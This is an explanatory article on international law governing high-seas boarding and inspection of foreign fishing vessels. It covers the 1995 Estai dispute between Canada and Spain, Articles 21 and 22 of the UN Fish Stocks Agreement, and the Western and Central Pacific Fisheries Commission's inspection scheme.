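# High-seas boarding and inspection of fishing vessels by states other than the flag state

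## Why can a state not simply inspect any fishing vessel on the high seas?

In high-seas boarding and inspection, officers of one state board another state's fishing vessel, in waters that belong to no state, to check whether the crew is following internationally agreed fishing rules. International law ordinarily forbids this unless the vessel's own state consents. Since 1995 many states have consented in advance, mainly through the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a treaty on fish that move between national waters and the high seas.

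The rule against boarding comes from the general law of the sea, most of which is now set out in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention lets a coastal state claim an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from its coast, where it controls fishing and may board and arrest foreign vessels that break its fishing laws. The ocean beyond these zones is the high seas, where vessels of every state may fish. No state governs these waters, so jurisdiction depends on a vessel's flag. Each vessel sails under the flag of one state, its flag state, and Article 92 of the Convention gives that state alone jurisdiction over the vessel on the high seas, which lawyers call exclusive jurisdiction. A Canadian patrol ship that meets a Spanish trawler 300 miles from the coast may watch it, photograph it and complain to Spain, but may not board it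 or arrest its captain without Spain's consent.

Article 92 allows exceptions only if the Convention or another treaty expressly makes them. Under Article 110, the "right of visit", a warship may board a foreign merchant or fishing vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or, for certain states only, unauthorised broadcasting. It may also board a vessel that seems to have no nationality, or one that seems to share the warship's nationality while showing a foreign flag or none. A separate rule, hot pursuit, covers a chase that begins in the coastal state's own waters over an offence against its laws there. Breaking fishing rules on the high seas is not a ground for boarding under Article 110. Fisheries patrols can sometimes board a vessel because it is stateless, but they need authority under another treaty to inspect a properly registered foreign vessel.

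### Shared fish and absent police

All this matters more because some fish cross the 200-mile line. Straddling stocks, including some cod, halibut, pollock and squid stocks, live partly inside a coastal state's zone and partly in the high seas next to it. Highly migratory stocks, such as tuna, swordfish and oceanic sharks, travel much further and may pass through several zones and the high seas between them. The 1982 Convention required the states concerned to cooperate over both kinds, but it gave them no framework or process for doing so, as Swan points out in *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a 2024 UN guide. Meanwhile, the fleets that had lost access to coastal waters moved further out. High-seas catches rose from an estimated 5 per cent of the world's marine catch in the 1970s to more than 10 per cent in the 1980s.

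States cooperate mainly through regional fisheries organizations, treaty bodies that each manage a stock or a stretch of ocean. The members take scientific advice, set a total catch, divide it into national quotas and agree on rules for nets, closed areas and reporting. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which dates from 1979, does this for the waters off Newfoundland. But these bodies have no courts or coastguards. A NAFO quota applies to a trawler only through the trawler's flag state, which has to write the quota into national law, monitor the vessel and punish a captain who ignores the quota.

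Control through the flag state proved weak. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an owner who disliked a quota could reregister the vessel in a state outside the organization that set it. The preamble to the Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) lists "vessel reflagging to escape controls" among the problems the treaty was meant to address. NAFO members could also opt out of a measure by objecting to it in time, and many flag states that accepted the rules enforced them poorly. Swan lists northwest Atlantic cod and Bering Sea pollock among the stocks that collapsed.

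Enforcement was poor partly because flag states had little incentive to police their own vessels. Suppose a state's fleet takes a tenth of the catch from a shared stock. When one of its vessels lands a tonne over quota, the owner keeps the value of the whole tonne, while other countries' fishers bear roughly nine tenths of the damage to future catches. If the flag state polices its fleet, it pays for the patrol ship, possibly an ocean away from home, while everybody shares the benefit. *Lessons from the “turbot war”* (2020), a journal article on the Canadian–Spanish dispute described below, reviews the economic models of this situation. The models all predict that states which do not cooperate end up with about the same result as an unregulated fishery. However, the article adds that NAFO managed its stocks reasonably well until the mid-1980s. Flag-state control could work while few states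 fished and their interests roughly matched, but there was little else to enforce the rules once they quarrelled.

### The *Estai* affair

The problem became famous through a dispute over the Grand Banks, shallow fishing grounds off Newfoundland whose outer edges lie beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. The cod there had collapsed, and a moratorium in the early 1990s eliminated some 50,000 Canadian jobs. Spanish and Portuguese trawlers kept fishing just outside that zone. *Lessons from the “turbot war”* reports that, by the Canadian fisheries department's count, foreign catches had exceeded quotas in the disputed area in five of the six years before 1993.

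According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998), the Canadian government introduced a bill on 10 May 1994 to allow its officers to board, search and arrest foreign fishing vessels in the high-seas part of NAFO's area, with disabling force if necessary. On the same day it changed the terms on which it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes over Canadian conservation measures in that area and their enforcement. The timing suggests that the government expected a legal challenge and did not want the Court to hear it. At first the regulations under the new law covered only stateless vessels and those flying the flags of Belize, the Cayman Islands, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone. They did not cover vessels from Spain, which was a member of NAFO through the European Union.

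Canada and the European Union then disputed the quotas for Greenland halibut, a flatfish also sold as turbot. NAFO set its first quota for the species at 27,000 tonnes for 1995 and voted six to five, with two abstentions, to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the Union 3,400. The Union, which had taken the largest share of the catch in the previous two years, objected and claimed 19,000 tonnes. On 3 March 1995 Canada added Spain and Portugal to its list of flags and banned their vessels from fishing for Greenland halibut in the disputed waters for the rest of the year.

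Six days later Canadian patrol vessels pursued the Spanish trawler *Estai*. A first attempt to board failed, and the trawler's crew cut the nets and fled. The chase lasted several hours, partly in dense fog, and the owner later claimed in court that the Canadians used a water cannon and gunfire. Armed officers boarded the ship about 245 miles from the Canadian coast, arrested the master, took the ship to St John's in Newfoundland and confiscated part of the catch. The authorities charged the ship and its master with illegal fishing for Greenland halibut. They released the master on bail on 12 March, and the ship three days later in return for a bond.

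Canada's case against the vessel went beyond the quota. Brian Tobin, the fisheries minister, alleged that it had a secret logbook and a net with mesh far below the legal size, Usborne (1995) reported in *Canada and Spain take fish war to UN* for *The Independent*. Down To Earth's *Canada and the European Union silence their cannons in their face-off* reports Canada's claim that 80 per cent of the halibut on board were less than half the length of a mature fish. Emma Bonino, the European fisheries commissioner, rejected the charges. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27–31 March 1995* (1995) records her reply that only the Canadian authorities had seen the net and that an inspection of the vessel on 17 January had found nothing unusual. The two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute over the mesh, and the evidence had come from officers who, in Spain's view, had no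 right to be aboard.

Spain's foreign ministry told Canada the next day that the boarding had breached the universally accepted customary rule "codified in Article 92". Custom mattered because neither country had yet ratified the Convention; Spain did so in 1997 and Canada in 2003. Canada replied that its inspectors had tried to board in accordance with international practice. This argument had some merit, since NAFO members already let one another's inspectors aboard. But that practice did not extend to arresting the master or taking the ship to a Canadian port, and prosecuting a Spanish vessel for breaking NAFO rules was still Spain's responsibility.

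The confrontation grew for some weeks. On 26 March Canadian patrol boats cut the nets of another Spanish trawler, and both sides sent warships. Spain took the case to the International Court of Justice on 28 March, but Canada and the European Union were already negotiating a deal, which they signed on 20 April. Canada promised to take Spain and Portugal off its list, and the Union insisted that the prosecution end. By then the attorney general had already dropped the charges and Canada had returned the bond and the bail; it later returned the confiscated catch. *The turbot war*, an article published by the fishworkers' support group ICSF, reports that the deal gave each side a quota of 10,000 tonnes and set up a pilot scheme to put an impartial observer on every Canadian and European vessel fishing on the high seas. NAFO adopted the joint proposals on control and enforcement that September.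 The parties agreed to disagree about whether Canada's law was valid.

The International Court of Justice did not decide whether the arrest was lawful either. On 4 December 1998, it ruled by twelve votes to five that it had no jurisdiction because the dispute fell within the exclusion Canada had written in 1994, so it never reached the merits (*Court declares that it has no jurisdiction to adjudicate upon the dispute*, 1998). Canada's Federal Court upheld the arrest under domestic law and found no excessive force, but awarded the owner about 137,000 Canadian dollars for legal costs, lost fishing time and fuel, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings. The owner's challenge to the regulations failed on appeal, in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Hijos*, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2007. These rulings settled only what Canadian statute allowed.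 The reaction of other governments in 1995 suggests that few thought international law allowed the arrest.

### From the Grand Banks to a treaty

Many of those governments were already taking part in a UN conference on straddling and highly migratory fish stocks. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio had called for the conference, which had been meeting since 1993, and its next session opened in New York on 27 March 1995, eighteen days after the arrest. Tobin came to make his case in person, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Tobin Fights Fish War at the UN* describes how he displayed the *Estai*'s net from a barge in the East River. He told delegates that Canada would go on acting alone until it had an alternative, and he listed high-seas enforcement among five things the conference had to deliver.

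Boarding was on the agenda before the *Estai* affair. In August 1994, many delegations had identified enforcement as central to the treaty, and they were already clearly divided over it. Coastal states wanted the power to act against foreign vessels that undermined agreed rules. States with distant-water fleets replied that arrest and detention by anyone except the flag state would break international law. The *Estai* affair showed both camps what they could expect if the talks failed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report shows that China, Poland and Norway all spoke against unilateral action, but Norway concluded that the world needed general rules, and Argentina argued that states acted alone because rules and cooperation were lacking. Japan still wanted a non-binding text, but it accepted that regional agreements could provide for enforcement, with safeguards against excess,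 which is close to what the conference finally agreed.

Negotiators did not settle Article 21, the provision on boarding, until the last days. Three days of talks before the final session had failed to resolve it, despite papers from the European Union, Japan and the United States. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Fifth Substantive Session of the Conference* (1995), informal consultations took up much of the second week and ran late into the night before delegates agreed on revisions. They adopted the Agreement by consensus on 4 August 1995. The Agreement uses the exception allowed by Article 92. A state that joins consents in advance to inspection by other parties' officers, so boarding no longer depends on a patrol captain's view of the emergency. The flag state keeps a leading role after the boarding.

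The Agreement entered into force on 11 December 2001, after thirty states had ratified or acceded. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* now lists 95 parties, including the European Union, with Sierra Leone the latest to join, on 2 February 2026. Canada ratified in 1999. Spain ratified in 2003, together with the European Union and most of its then members. Japan and South Korea, both wary in 1995, joined in 2006 and 2008. The United States was the third state to join, although it has never become a party to the 1982 Convention.

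China is the most important state that has not joined the Agreement, since it has the world's largest distant-water fleet. Peru, Mexico, Argentina, Malaysia, Myanmar and Türkiye have not joined either. Peru's absence matters less because its enormous anchovy catch comes mostly from its own waters, where no foreign inspector would have a claim to board anyway. An inspecting state cannot invoke the Agreement against a vessel whose flag state has not joined it, but it may still be able to board under the rules of a regional organization to which both states belong. China has accepted inspection on that basis in the western and central Pacific.

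## What does Article 21 allow an inspecting state to do?

Article 21 of the Fish Stocks Agreement allows inspectors from one state to board another state's fishing vessel on the high seas, check it against the regional fishing rules and report any breach to the flag state. If the breach looks serious and the flag state does nothing, the inspectors may stay aboard and have the vessel brought to port. The inspecting state may not fine the owner or prosecute the master unless the flag state authorises it. Article 22 sets out how inspectors and crew must behave.

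### Who may board whom

The inspecting state must be a party to the Agreement and a member of the regional fisheries organization that manages the waters. The flag state need only be a party to the Agreement, which means it accepts boarding in every high-seas area that such an organization covers, even if it never joined the organization. Albania, for example, became the 96th party when it acceded on 24 June 2026, according to the United Nations status list for the treaty. Albania is not a member of NAFO, yet since 24 July Canadian inspectors may board an Albanian trawler in NAFO's high-seas area. Albania would have to join NAFO before its own inspectors could board a Canadian trawler there.

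This rule makes it harder to escape a quota by reregistering a vessel outside the organization that set it. According to Swan, coastal states pressed for the rule in the negotiations, while states with distant-water fleets opposed enforcement against non-members' vessels without the flag state's consent. The coastal states prevailed, but the rule covers only flag states that join the Agreement. Article 17 separately forbids a party to license vessels to fish a regulated stock unless the party belongs to the organization or agrees to apply its rules, so a non-member's trawler may be committing a violation simply by fishing there.

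Unlike the right of visit, boarding under Article 21(1) does not require suspicion. The boarding need only serve to ensure compliance with the organization's conservation measures, so a patrol ship may pick vessels at random. A state that joins the Agreement cannot opt out of this, because Article 42 forbids reservations. Article 18 also obliges each flag state to put its consent into national law by requiring its vessels to admit other states' authorised inspectors and to keep their fishing licences on board.

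Article 21(2) requires the members of each organization to agree on a boarding procedure, which inspectors then follow in place of the basic one in Article 22. Members could otherwise have blocked boarding indefinitely by refusing to agree on a procedure, so Article 21(3) sets a default. If an organization had no procedure within two years of the Agreement's adoption, its members may board under Articles 21 and 22 until it adopts one. The treaty text counts the two years from adoption, although Swan counts them from entry into force. They therefore ended on 4 August 1997, more than four years before the Agreement entered into force. As a result, the default has been available since entry into force in any region that lacked its own procedure.

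When the European Union signed in June 1996, it declared that the Agreement gave no state a right to take unilateral measures during the two years, and that afterwards states could act only as Articles 21 and 22 provide. The Union presumably had the seizure of the *Estai* in mind.

### The visit

Before it begins inspections, the inspecting state must tell every state whose vessels fish in the region what identification its inspectors carry. Its patrol ships must be clearly marked as being on government service. Each party must also designate an authority to receive notifications, so that a patrol captain knows whom to contact. Swan notes that the UN General Assembly has urged parties to do these things, which suggests that some had not.

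The master must let the inspectors board promptly and safely. The inspectors present their credentials and a copy of the rules they are checking. They start notifying the flag state only "at the time of the boarding", so under the Agreement the flag state has no chance to veto the visit or warn the vessel beforehand. Throughout the inspection, the master may contact the flag state's authorities, and the inspectors may contact the authorities of both states.

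Article 22(2) allows the inspectors to examine the vessel and its licence, gear, equipment, records, facilities and fish, along with any other documents they need to verify compliance. On a trawler they might measure the net's mesh, compare the logbook with the contents of the hold and check that the licence matches the name on the hull. Their authority covers the organization's rules for straddling and highly migratory stocks, and the Agreement gives them no power to search for drugs or enforce labour law. When France signed, it declared that Articles 21 and 22 apply only to fishing, and that no other treaty could extend them to merchant ships or to subjects other than fisheries conservation. i-law's *Conservation of Fish Stocks Agreement, 1995*, an entry in a maritime law database, reproduces the declaration.

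Inspectors must interfere with fishing as little as possible, follow accepted safety practice and, where practicable, avoid spoiling the catch. Article 21(10) also forbids inspections that amount to harassment. The Agreement does not define harassment, but boarding the same vessel every few days without finding a violation would probably qualify. The master must cooperate with the inspectors, must not obstruct or intimidate them, and must give them reasonable facilities, including food and accommodation if the inspection runs long.

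At the end of the inspection, the inspectors write a report and give copies to the master and the flag state's authorities. The master may have an objection or statement included in the report, so the flag state has a second account from the start, though hardly an independent one. If the inspectors have found no evidence of a serious violation, they must then leave the vessel promptly.

### If the master refuses

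Article 22(4) makes the flag state responsible for dealing with a master who refuses inspection. The flag state must order the master to submit immediately, unless accepted safety practice requires a delay, as it might in heavy seas. If the master still refuses, the flag state must suspend the vessel's authorisation to fish, order it straight back to port and tell the inspecting state what it has done.

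This would end the trip early, so it could be a strong deterrent to the owner. But only the flag state can impose it, and the Agreement provides no substitute if the flag state does not. Inspectors may bring a vessel to port only after boarding and inspecting it, so they cannot do so if the master has kept them off the ship. Governments have differed on whether the rule on force allows inspectors to force their way aboard.

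### From an alleged violation to a case

If the inspection gives "clear grounds for believing" that the vessel has broken a conservation measure, the inspecting state must secure evidence where appropriate and promptly notify the flag state of the alleged violation. The flag state has three working days after receiving the notice to respond, unless the regional procedure sets a different period. It may either investigate the case itself and, if the evidence warrants, take enforcement action, or authorise the inspecting state to investigate. If authorised, the inspecting state reports its findings, and the flag state either acts on them or authorises the inspecting state to take enforcement action that the flag state specifies.

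The flag state must reply within three days, but its investigation may take much longer. Article 19 requires it to investigate "immediately and fully" and to report on progress and outcome. The flag state's penalties must be severe enough to discourage violations and must deprive offenders of their profit. After a serious violation, it must also keep the vessel from fishing on the high seas until the owner has complied with any outstanding penalty. None of these duties has a fixed deadline. A flag state can therefore meet the three-day deadline with a short message promising to investigate, and for some time at least, the inspecting state will find it hard to show that the promise was empty.

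What happens if no reply comes depends on how serious the alleged violation is. Article 21(11) lists the serious ones:

- fishing without a valid licence from the flag state;
- failing to keep accurate catch records, or seriously misreporting the catch;
- fishing in a closed area or a closed season, without a quota, or after using the quota up;
- targeting a stock that is under a moratorium or a fishing ban;
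- using prohibited gear;
- falsifying or concealing the vessel's markings, identity or registration;
- concealing, tampering with or disposing of evidence;
- committing several violations that together amount to serious disregard of the rules;
- any other violation that the regional organization specifies in its own procedure.

The list is broad enough to include inaccurate catch records, with no minimum quantity or proof of intent required. In theory, careless record-keeping could therefore give an inspecting state the same powers as fishing under a false name. Article 21(16) limits this risk somewhat by requiring any action by a state other than the flag state to be proportionate to the seriousness of the violation. Refusing to admit inspectors is not on the list, although a regional organization may add it.

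If the violation is not on the list, the inspectors have to leave and have no further power over the vessel, even if the flag state fails to reply. The inspecting state can still raise the matter in the regional organization. Under Article 20(7), the members may use the organization's procedures to deter the vessel from fishing on the high seas in the region until the flag state takes appropriate action.

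When there are clear grounds to suspect a serious violation and the flag state neither replies nor takes the required action, Article 21(8) lets the inspectors stay aboard, secure evidence and make the master help them investigate further. Where appropriate, this includes taking the vessel to the nearest appropriate port, or to another port that the regional procedure specifies. The inspecting state must immediately tell the flag state which port the vessel is going to, and the states involved must look after the crew regardless of nationality. The inspecting state reports the results of the investigation to the flag state and the regional organization.

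Article 21 does not make clear whether inspectors who find evidence of a serious violation may stay on board during the three working days the flag state has to respond. They have no duty to leave promptly, but their express right to remain begins only when the flag state has failed to respond or act. A cautious inspecting state might withdraw its officers and have the patrol ship follow the vessel.

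Even with the vessel in port, the inspecting state may only investigate. Article 21 does not mention arrest, and the inspecting state needs the flag state's authorisation to take enforcement action of the kind described in Article 21(7). The flag state may take over the case at any time under Article 21(12). Once the flag state acts to fulfil its own duties and asks for the vessel, the inspecting state must release the vessel and hand over full information on the investigation so far.

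### One boarding and two flag states

Much depends on the flag state, as a hypothetical case shows. A trawler is fishing in a high-seas area whose regional organization has not adopted a boarding procedure, so the default rule applies. Inspectors board it on Tuesday 2 June and start notifying the flag state. They find a net with a 100-millimetre mesh where the rules require 130, and they estimate that the hold contains 60 tonnes of fish, while the logbook shows 40. The master objects that the net is a spare and has never been in the water, and the inspectors record this objection in their report. If the inspectors are right, the vessel has committed two serious violations, because Article 21 lists both prohibited gear and inaccurate records as such. The flag state receives the formal notification that evening and has until the end of Friday 5 June to respond.

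Suppose first that the flag state cooperates. On Thursday 4 June it replies that it will investigate, and it orders the trawler home. The inspectors hand over their photographs and measurements and leave. The trawler docks on 15 June, and the flag state's own officers weigh the catch at 61 tonnes. On 1 September the flag state fines the owner more than the 21 unrecorded tonnes were worth, suspends the licence for six months and reports the outcome to the inspecting state and the organization. If the flag state had been short of investigators, it could have authorised the inspecting state on 4 June to investigate, and decided the penalty after seeing the results.

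Now suppose the flag state doesn't reply. On Saturday 6 June the inspectors may use Article 21(8). They seal the hold and require the master to sail to the nearest appropriate port, which is in the inspecting state, and their government tells the flag state where the trawler is going. The trawler arrives on Tuesday 9 June. Investigators weigh 61 tonnes of fish, and on 11 June the inspecting state sends its findings to the flag state and the organization. The inspecting state has good evidence but no power to impose a penalty. On 15 June the flag state answers, opens proceedings and asks for the vessel. The inspecting state must release the trawler along with its findings, and the flag state's authorities decide what the owner will pay.

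If the flag state never answered, the inspecting state would still have no power under Article 21 to fine the owner. Even without a conviction, the owner might lose quite a lot of money. The trawler has lost at least several days' fishing, and Article 23 allows a port state to make rules against landing fish once it has established that the vessel caught them in a way that undermines regional measures.

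Had the same rules applied to the *Estai* affair, Canada could have boarded the trawler lawfully, and the illegal net and secret logbook it alleged would both have counted as serious violations. But Canada would have had to notify Spain and wait up to three working days before taking the ship anywhere. Spain protested the day after the arrest and could have announced an investigation just as quickly, which would probably have kept the *Estai* out of St John's.

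### When has a flag state acted?

The European Union has tried to strengthen the flag state's position further. The Union and its members state, in declarations reproduced in the United Nations depositary record, that once a flag state declares that it intends to exercise its authority over a vessel, the inspecting state may exercise no further authority under Article 21. The treaty text, however, requires more than a declared intention. The flag state must investigate "without delay", and in a serious case the inspectors gain further powers if it fails to take the required action.

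The Union also declared that a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges is not a failure to act. This position is easier to defend, because Article 21(6) requires enforcement action only if the evidence warrants it. But the declaration refers to discretion "in the light of all the facts of a case", and those facts might include some unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

According to i-law, Canada, Norway and Russia have refused in advance to accept declarations that change the Agreement's effect, and Chile made a similar statement when it joined in 2016. None of them named a particular declaration, and it is arguable whether the Union's declarations interpret the text or alter it. A party could put that question to a court or tribunal. Article 30 applies the compulsory dispute procedures of the 1982 Convention to disputes over the Agreement, even for parties, such as the United States,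 that never joined the Convention. Canada and Chile have opted out of those procedures for the categories of dispute that the Convention allows states to exclude.

### Force and liability

Article 22(1)(f) requires inspectors to avoid force except to ensure their own safety and where they are obstructed in their work. Even then, they may use no more force than the circumstances reasonably require. The "and" joining safety and obstruction can be read in two ways. If either condition is enough, inspectors may break a lock when a master calmly refuses to open the hold, but if both are required, they may use force only when the obstruction also puts them in danger.

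China took the narrower view when it signed the Agreement on 6 November 1996. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, it said inspectors may use force only when crew members violently obstruct an inspection and endanger inspectors whose authorisation has been properly verified. Even then, inspectors may use force only against the people committing the violence, never against the vessel as a whole or the rest of the crew. On this reading, a patrol ship could not fire at a fleeing trawler's engine or foul its propeller, and inspectors could not force their way aboard if the master merely refused to lower the boarding ladder.

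China also said in its statement that enforcement by an inspecting state under Article 21(7) involves sovereignty and national law, so the inspecting state must keep to the mode and scope that the flag state has authorised. This adds little to the treaty, which already limits the inspecting state to the action that the flag state specifies, but the statement's passage on force does add a restriction. China has not ratified the Agreement, so its statement does not govern boardings under Article 21, but it shows which provisions worried the government.

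In its 2003 declarations, the European Union also calls force an exceptional measure and demands strict proportionality, though it does not rule out action against the vessel. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered Article 22(1)(f) in *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)*, a 1999 case over Guinea's arrest of a tanker. Swan reports that the tribunal found Guinea had used excessive force and endangered human life, violating the flag state's rights. The Agreement had not yet taken effect, which suggests that similar limits bind states that have never joined it.

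Article 21(18) makes an inspecting state liable for damage or loss arising from action that is unlawful or that exceeds what was reasonably required "in the light of available information". If inspectors take a trawler to port on a hunch, their government may owe the owner the value of the lost trip. The owner may have no claim if the inspectors followed the rules and acted on good evidence, even if that evidence later turns out to be wrong.

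### Exceptions and special cases

Under Article 21(15), members of a regional organization may agree to limit boarding "as between themselves" if the organization has an "alternative mechanism" that effectively ensures compliance with its measures. The mechanism could be observers on the fishing vessels or satellite tracking. The Agreement sets no test for effectiveness and appoints nobody to assess it, so the members are the first to judge their own mechanism. Fishing states that dislike boarding could judge it leniently. The exception does not cover the vessels of parties outside the organization.

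Stateless vessels have less protection. Under Article 21(17), as under the right of visit, a state may board and inspect a fishing vessel if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting that the vessel has no nationality. There is no flag state to notify or to take over the case. If the evidence warrants, the boarding state may take appropriate action under international law, but the article does not settle whether that includes seizing the vessel and prosecuting its crew for fishing on the high seas.

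Article 21(14) also applies this procedure in national waters. If a member of the organization has clear grounds for believing that a vessel broke the regional rules on the high seas, and the vessel enters that member's waters during the same trip, the member can inspect it there. The member must still notify the flag state and give it the chance to act.

### How far does this depart from flag-state control?

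Swan, following the legal scholar Hayashi, describes the Agreement as the first global instrument to provide for boarding of fishing vessels on the high seas by states other than the flag state. Regional arrangements such as NAFO's already existed, so only the global reach was new. Swan adds that the safeguards preserve the flag state's right to assert its primary jurisdiction and encourage it to do so. Rengifo Lozano (2001), in *International Regime for Fisheries on the High Seas*, gives the change more weight and argues that the emerging regime was limiting and reshaping the freedom of fishing. He also argues that state sovereignty is compatible with progress on shared problems. Article 21 supports this argument, since boarding depends on consent that each flag state gave by exercising its sovereignty.

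Franckx raised the more technical question of whether the Agreement departs from the rule that a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. States that have joined neither the Agreement nor the regional organization present no difficulty, because Article 21 gives nobody a right to board their vessels. A state that has joined only the Agreement is a harder case. It has consented to inspection, but the inspectors will apply the organization's rules, on which it had no vote, including rules adopted after it joined the Agreement. Lawyers can still call this consent, though it is much more open-ended than agreeing to a known list of rules.

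Article 21 therefore gives inspecting states substantial power to board vessels despite the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, but little power to punish violations. A flag state that has joined the Agreement cannot lawfully keep inspectors off its vessels merely because it objects to their presence. Once inspectors have found a suspected violation, the flag state can regain control by meeting its existing obligations under Article 19. Coastal and fishing states compromised over arrest by allowing an inspecting state to bring a vessel to port, but only in a serious case and only while the flag state fails to act.

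## How does a boarding work in the western and central Pacific?

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) is the regional organization for tuna and other highly migratory fish from East Asia and Australia to Hawaii and French Polynesia. Its 26 members include the Pacific island states, the United States, the European Union, and four governments with large distant-water fleets: China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its rules for members boarding one another's vessels resemble Articles 21 and 22 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, but they are based on the commission's own convention, so they also bind China, which never ratified the Agreement.

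Article 26 of that convention, which negotiators adopted in Honolulu in September 2000, requires the commission to establish boarding procedures and each member to make its vessels accept them. It also borrows a default rule from the Agreement. If the members had not agreed on a procedure or an effective alternative within two years of the convention's entry into force, Articles 21 and 22 of the Agreement would apply as if they were part of the convention. The convention entered into force in June 2004, and the members adopted their procedure in December 2006, about six months after the deadline. The default gave reluctant fishing states a reason to negotiate. Article 21 lets inspectors take a vessel to port in some serious cases, which the members' procedure does not allow.

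That procedure was Conservation and Management Measure (CMM) 2006-08, which lasted 19 years. In December 2025 the commission replaced it with CMM 2025-07, which took effect on 3 February 2026. The new text, published in WCPFC's *Provisional Meeting Outcomes and Attachments* (2025), repeats the old one almost word for word. The only substantive change concerns cameras on fishing vessels, and it affects only which vessels inspectors should board first.

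### Who may inspect

Every member's vessels must accept boarding, but a member may board other members' vessels only after it has notified the commission and registered its patrol ships. For each ship, it sends a photograph, the registration number and the radio call sign. It also confirms that the ship carries clear government markings and that the crew has trained for boardings. It names the authority that employs the inspectors and confirms that they know the fisheries and the rules. The commission's executive director checks this information and adds the ship and the authority to a register. Members must pass the register on to each of their fishing vessels in the area, so a master can check whether a patrol ship is authorized to carry out boardings.

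Navy ships may take part if the inspectors have full training in fisheries enforcement or authority under national law. The measure also invites members to put their inspectors on one another's patrol ships. This could help the smaller island states, several of which have only one or two ships on the register.

By May 2026, 17 members had given notice and had 239 active ships on the register, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026). A year earlier, WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspection (HSBI) Scheme* (2025) counted 16 members and 233 ships. Solomon Islands was the latest to join. In 2026, the United States had 90 of the ships, Australia 54, China 26, Chinese Taipei 20 and France 12. The Cook Islands, Papua New Guinea, Tuvalu and Vanuatu had one each. The nine members that have not given notice include the European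 Union, Indonesia and the Philippines. These nine members cannot board other members' vessels, though their own vessels may still be boarded.

China gave notice in 2024 and already has the third-longest list of ships on the register. This is quite a change, since China objected to forceful boarding in 1996 and then stayed out of the Fish Stocks Agreement. But registration only means that a ship is allowed to inspect, and the commission's inspection totals, which run into 2026, include none by China.

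### Chinese Taipei as a "fishing entity"

Taiwan takes part in the commission as Chinese Taipei. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not join the convention as an ordinary contracting party. The convention instead allows a "fishing entity" to agree to be bound by its rules. The boarding measure gives the right to board to contracting parties, but paragraph 6 also applies the whole procedure between a contracting party and a fishing entity, once the contracting party has notified the commission that it wants this. This applies unless the commission decides otherwise.

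Seven members had made that notification by May 2026: Australia, Canada, the Cook Islands, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. The wording is reciprocal, so Australian and Taiwanese inspectors may board each other's vessels. All six members that reported inspecting Taiwanese vessels in 2025 were among the seven.

China and South Korea have not made the notification, so on a plain reading, Chinese and Taiwanese inspectors have no right under the measure to board each other's vessels. The gap matters because China and Taiwan have two of the three largest fleets in the commission's area by number of vessels, but it keeps fisheries inspection out of the larger dispute over Taiwan's status.

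### Which vessels come first

As under Article 21, inspectors need no suspicion. They may board any member's vessel that is engaged, or reportedly has engaged, in a fishery that the convention regulates. Patrol ships can reach only a small part of the fleet, however, and paragraph 10 lists the vessels to which inspectors may give priority:

- members' vessels that are missing from the commission's record of fishing vessels;
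- vessels that inspectors reasonably believe have broken the rules;
- vessels whose flag member sends no patrol ships to the area to monitor its own fleet;
- vessels with neither an observer nor a functioning electronic monitoring system on board;
- large tuna vessels;
- vessels with a known history of violations.

The commission changed the fourth item in 2025. Under the old text, a vessel moved up the list if it had no observer, a person who sails with the vessel to record what it catches. Now a vessel moves up on this ground only if it also lacks a working electronic monitoring system, which uses cameras and sensors for much the same purpose. South Korea proposed the change, and its *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) argues that the change would "somehow incentivize" vessels to carry one or the other.

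The incentive is probably weak. As Korea itself points out, paragraph 10 is not binding, so an inspector can still board a vessel however many cameras it carries. The measure also does not define a "functioning" system, and in December 2025 the commission was still asking a working group to draft rules for an electronic monitoring programme. Until those rules exist, an inspector who reads the list literally would more or less have to accept that a camera approved by the flag state is functioning.

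The third item may matter more to governments. If a member patrols its own fleet on the high seas, foreign inspectors have one less reason to choose its vessels. That could be one reason for members with large fleets to send patrol ships, although inspectors could still choose their vessels on several other grounds in the list.

These priorities are in some tension with the rule that members must carry out boardings without discrimination. Under paragraph 9, they must take account of observers on board, how often a vessel has been inspected and what inspectors found. Paragraph 47 suggests that they spread boardings fairly among members' fleets while remaining able to investigate possible serious violations. A flag state whose vessels are boarded often can therefore complain of unfairness, and the inspecting state can reply that it was following the priorities.

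### From the radio call to the deck

The patrol ship approaches flying the commission's inspection flag. Before boarding, it must try to contact the fishing vessel by radio or signal, identify itself and tell the master that it intends to inspect under the commission's authority. It must also start notifying the flag state, slightly earlier than Article 22 requires, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

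The notice can now go through an online reporting system that the commission launched on 26 March 2025. If the inspecting member enters an "intent to board" directly, the system automatically alerts the flag state. The notice also prompts the commission's staff to check whether the vessel's satellite tracking unit is still transmitting. A WCPFC help page lists the later entries: the boarding took place, the final report is ready, the patrol cancelled the boarding (because of bad weather, for example), or the master refused. One entry covers both boardings and "interrogations", in which the officers question the master by radio and may never go aboard.

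Many masters and inspectors do not share a language. The measure therefore requires inspectors to do their best to use a language the master understands and, if necessary, to use a standard questionnaire in several languages. The commission adopted a new version of the questionnaire in December 2025. It opens with a script for radio channel 16, followed by questions about the vessel's flag, call sign and last port, the fish on board, the number and nationalities of the crew, and any weapons. The inspectors can tell the master to expect them in five, fifteen or thirty minutes, or when the current fishing operation ends. They ask for a secure ladder that hangs 1 to 1.5 metres above the water and warn that throwing prohibited fish overboard may count as obstruction.

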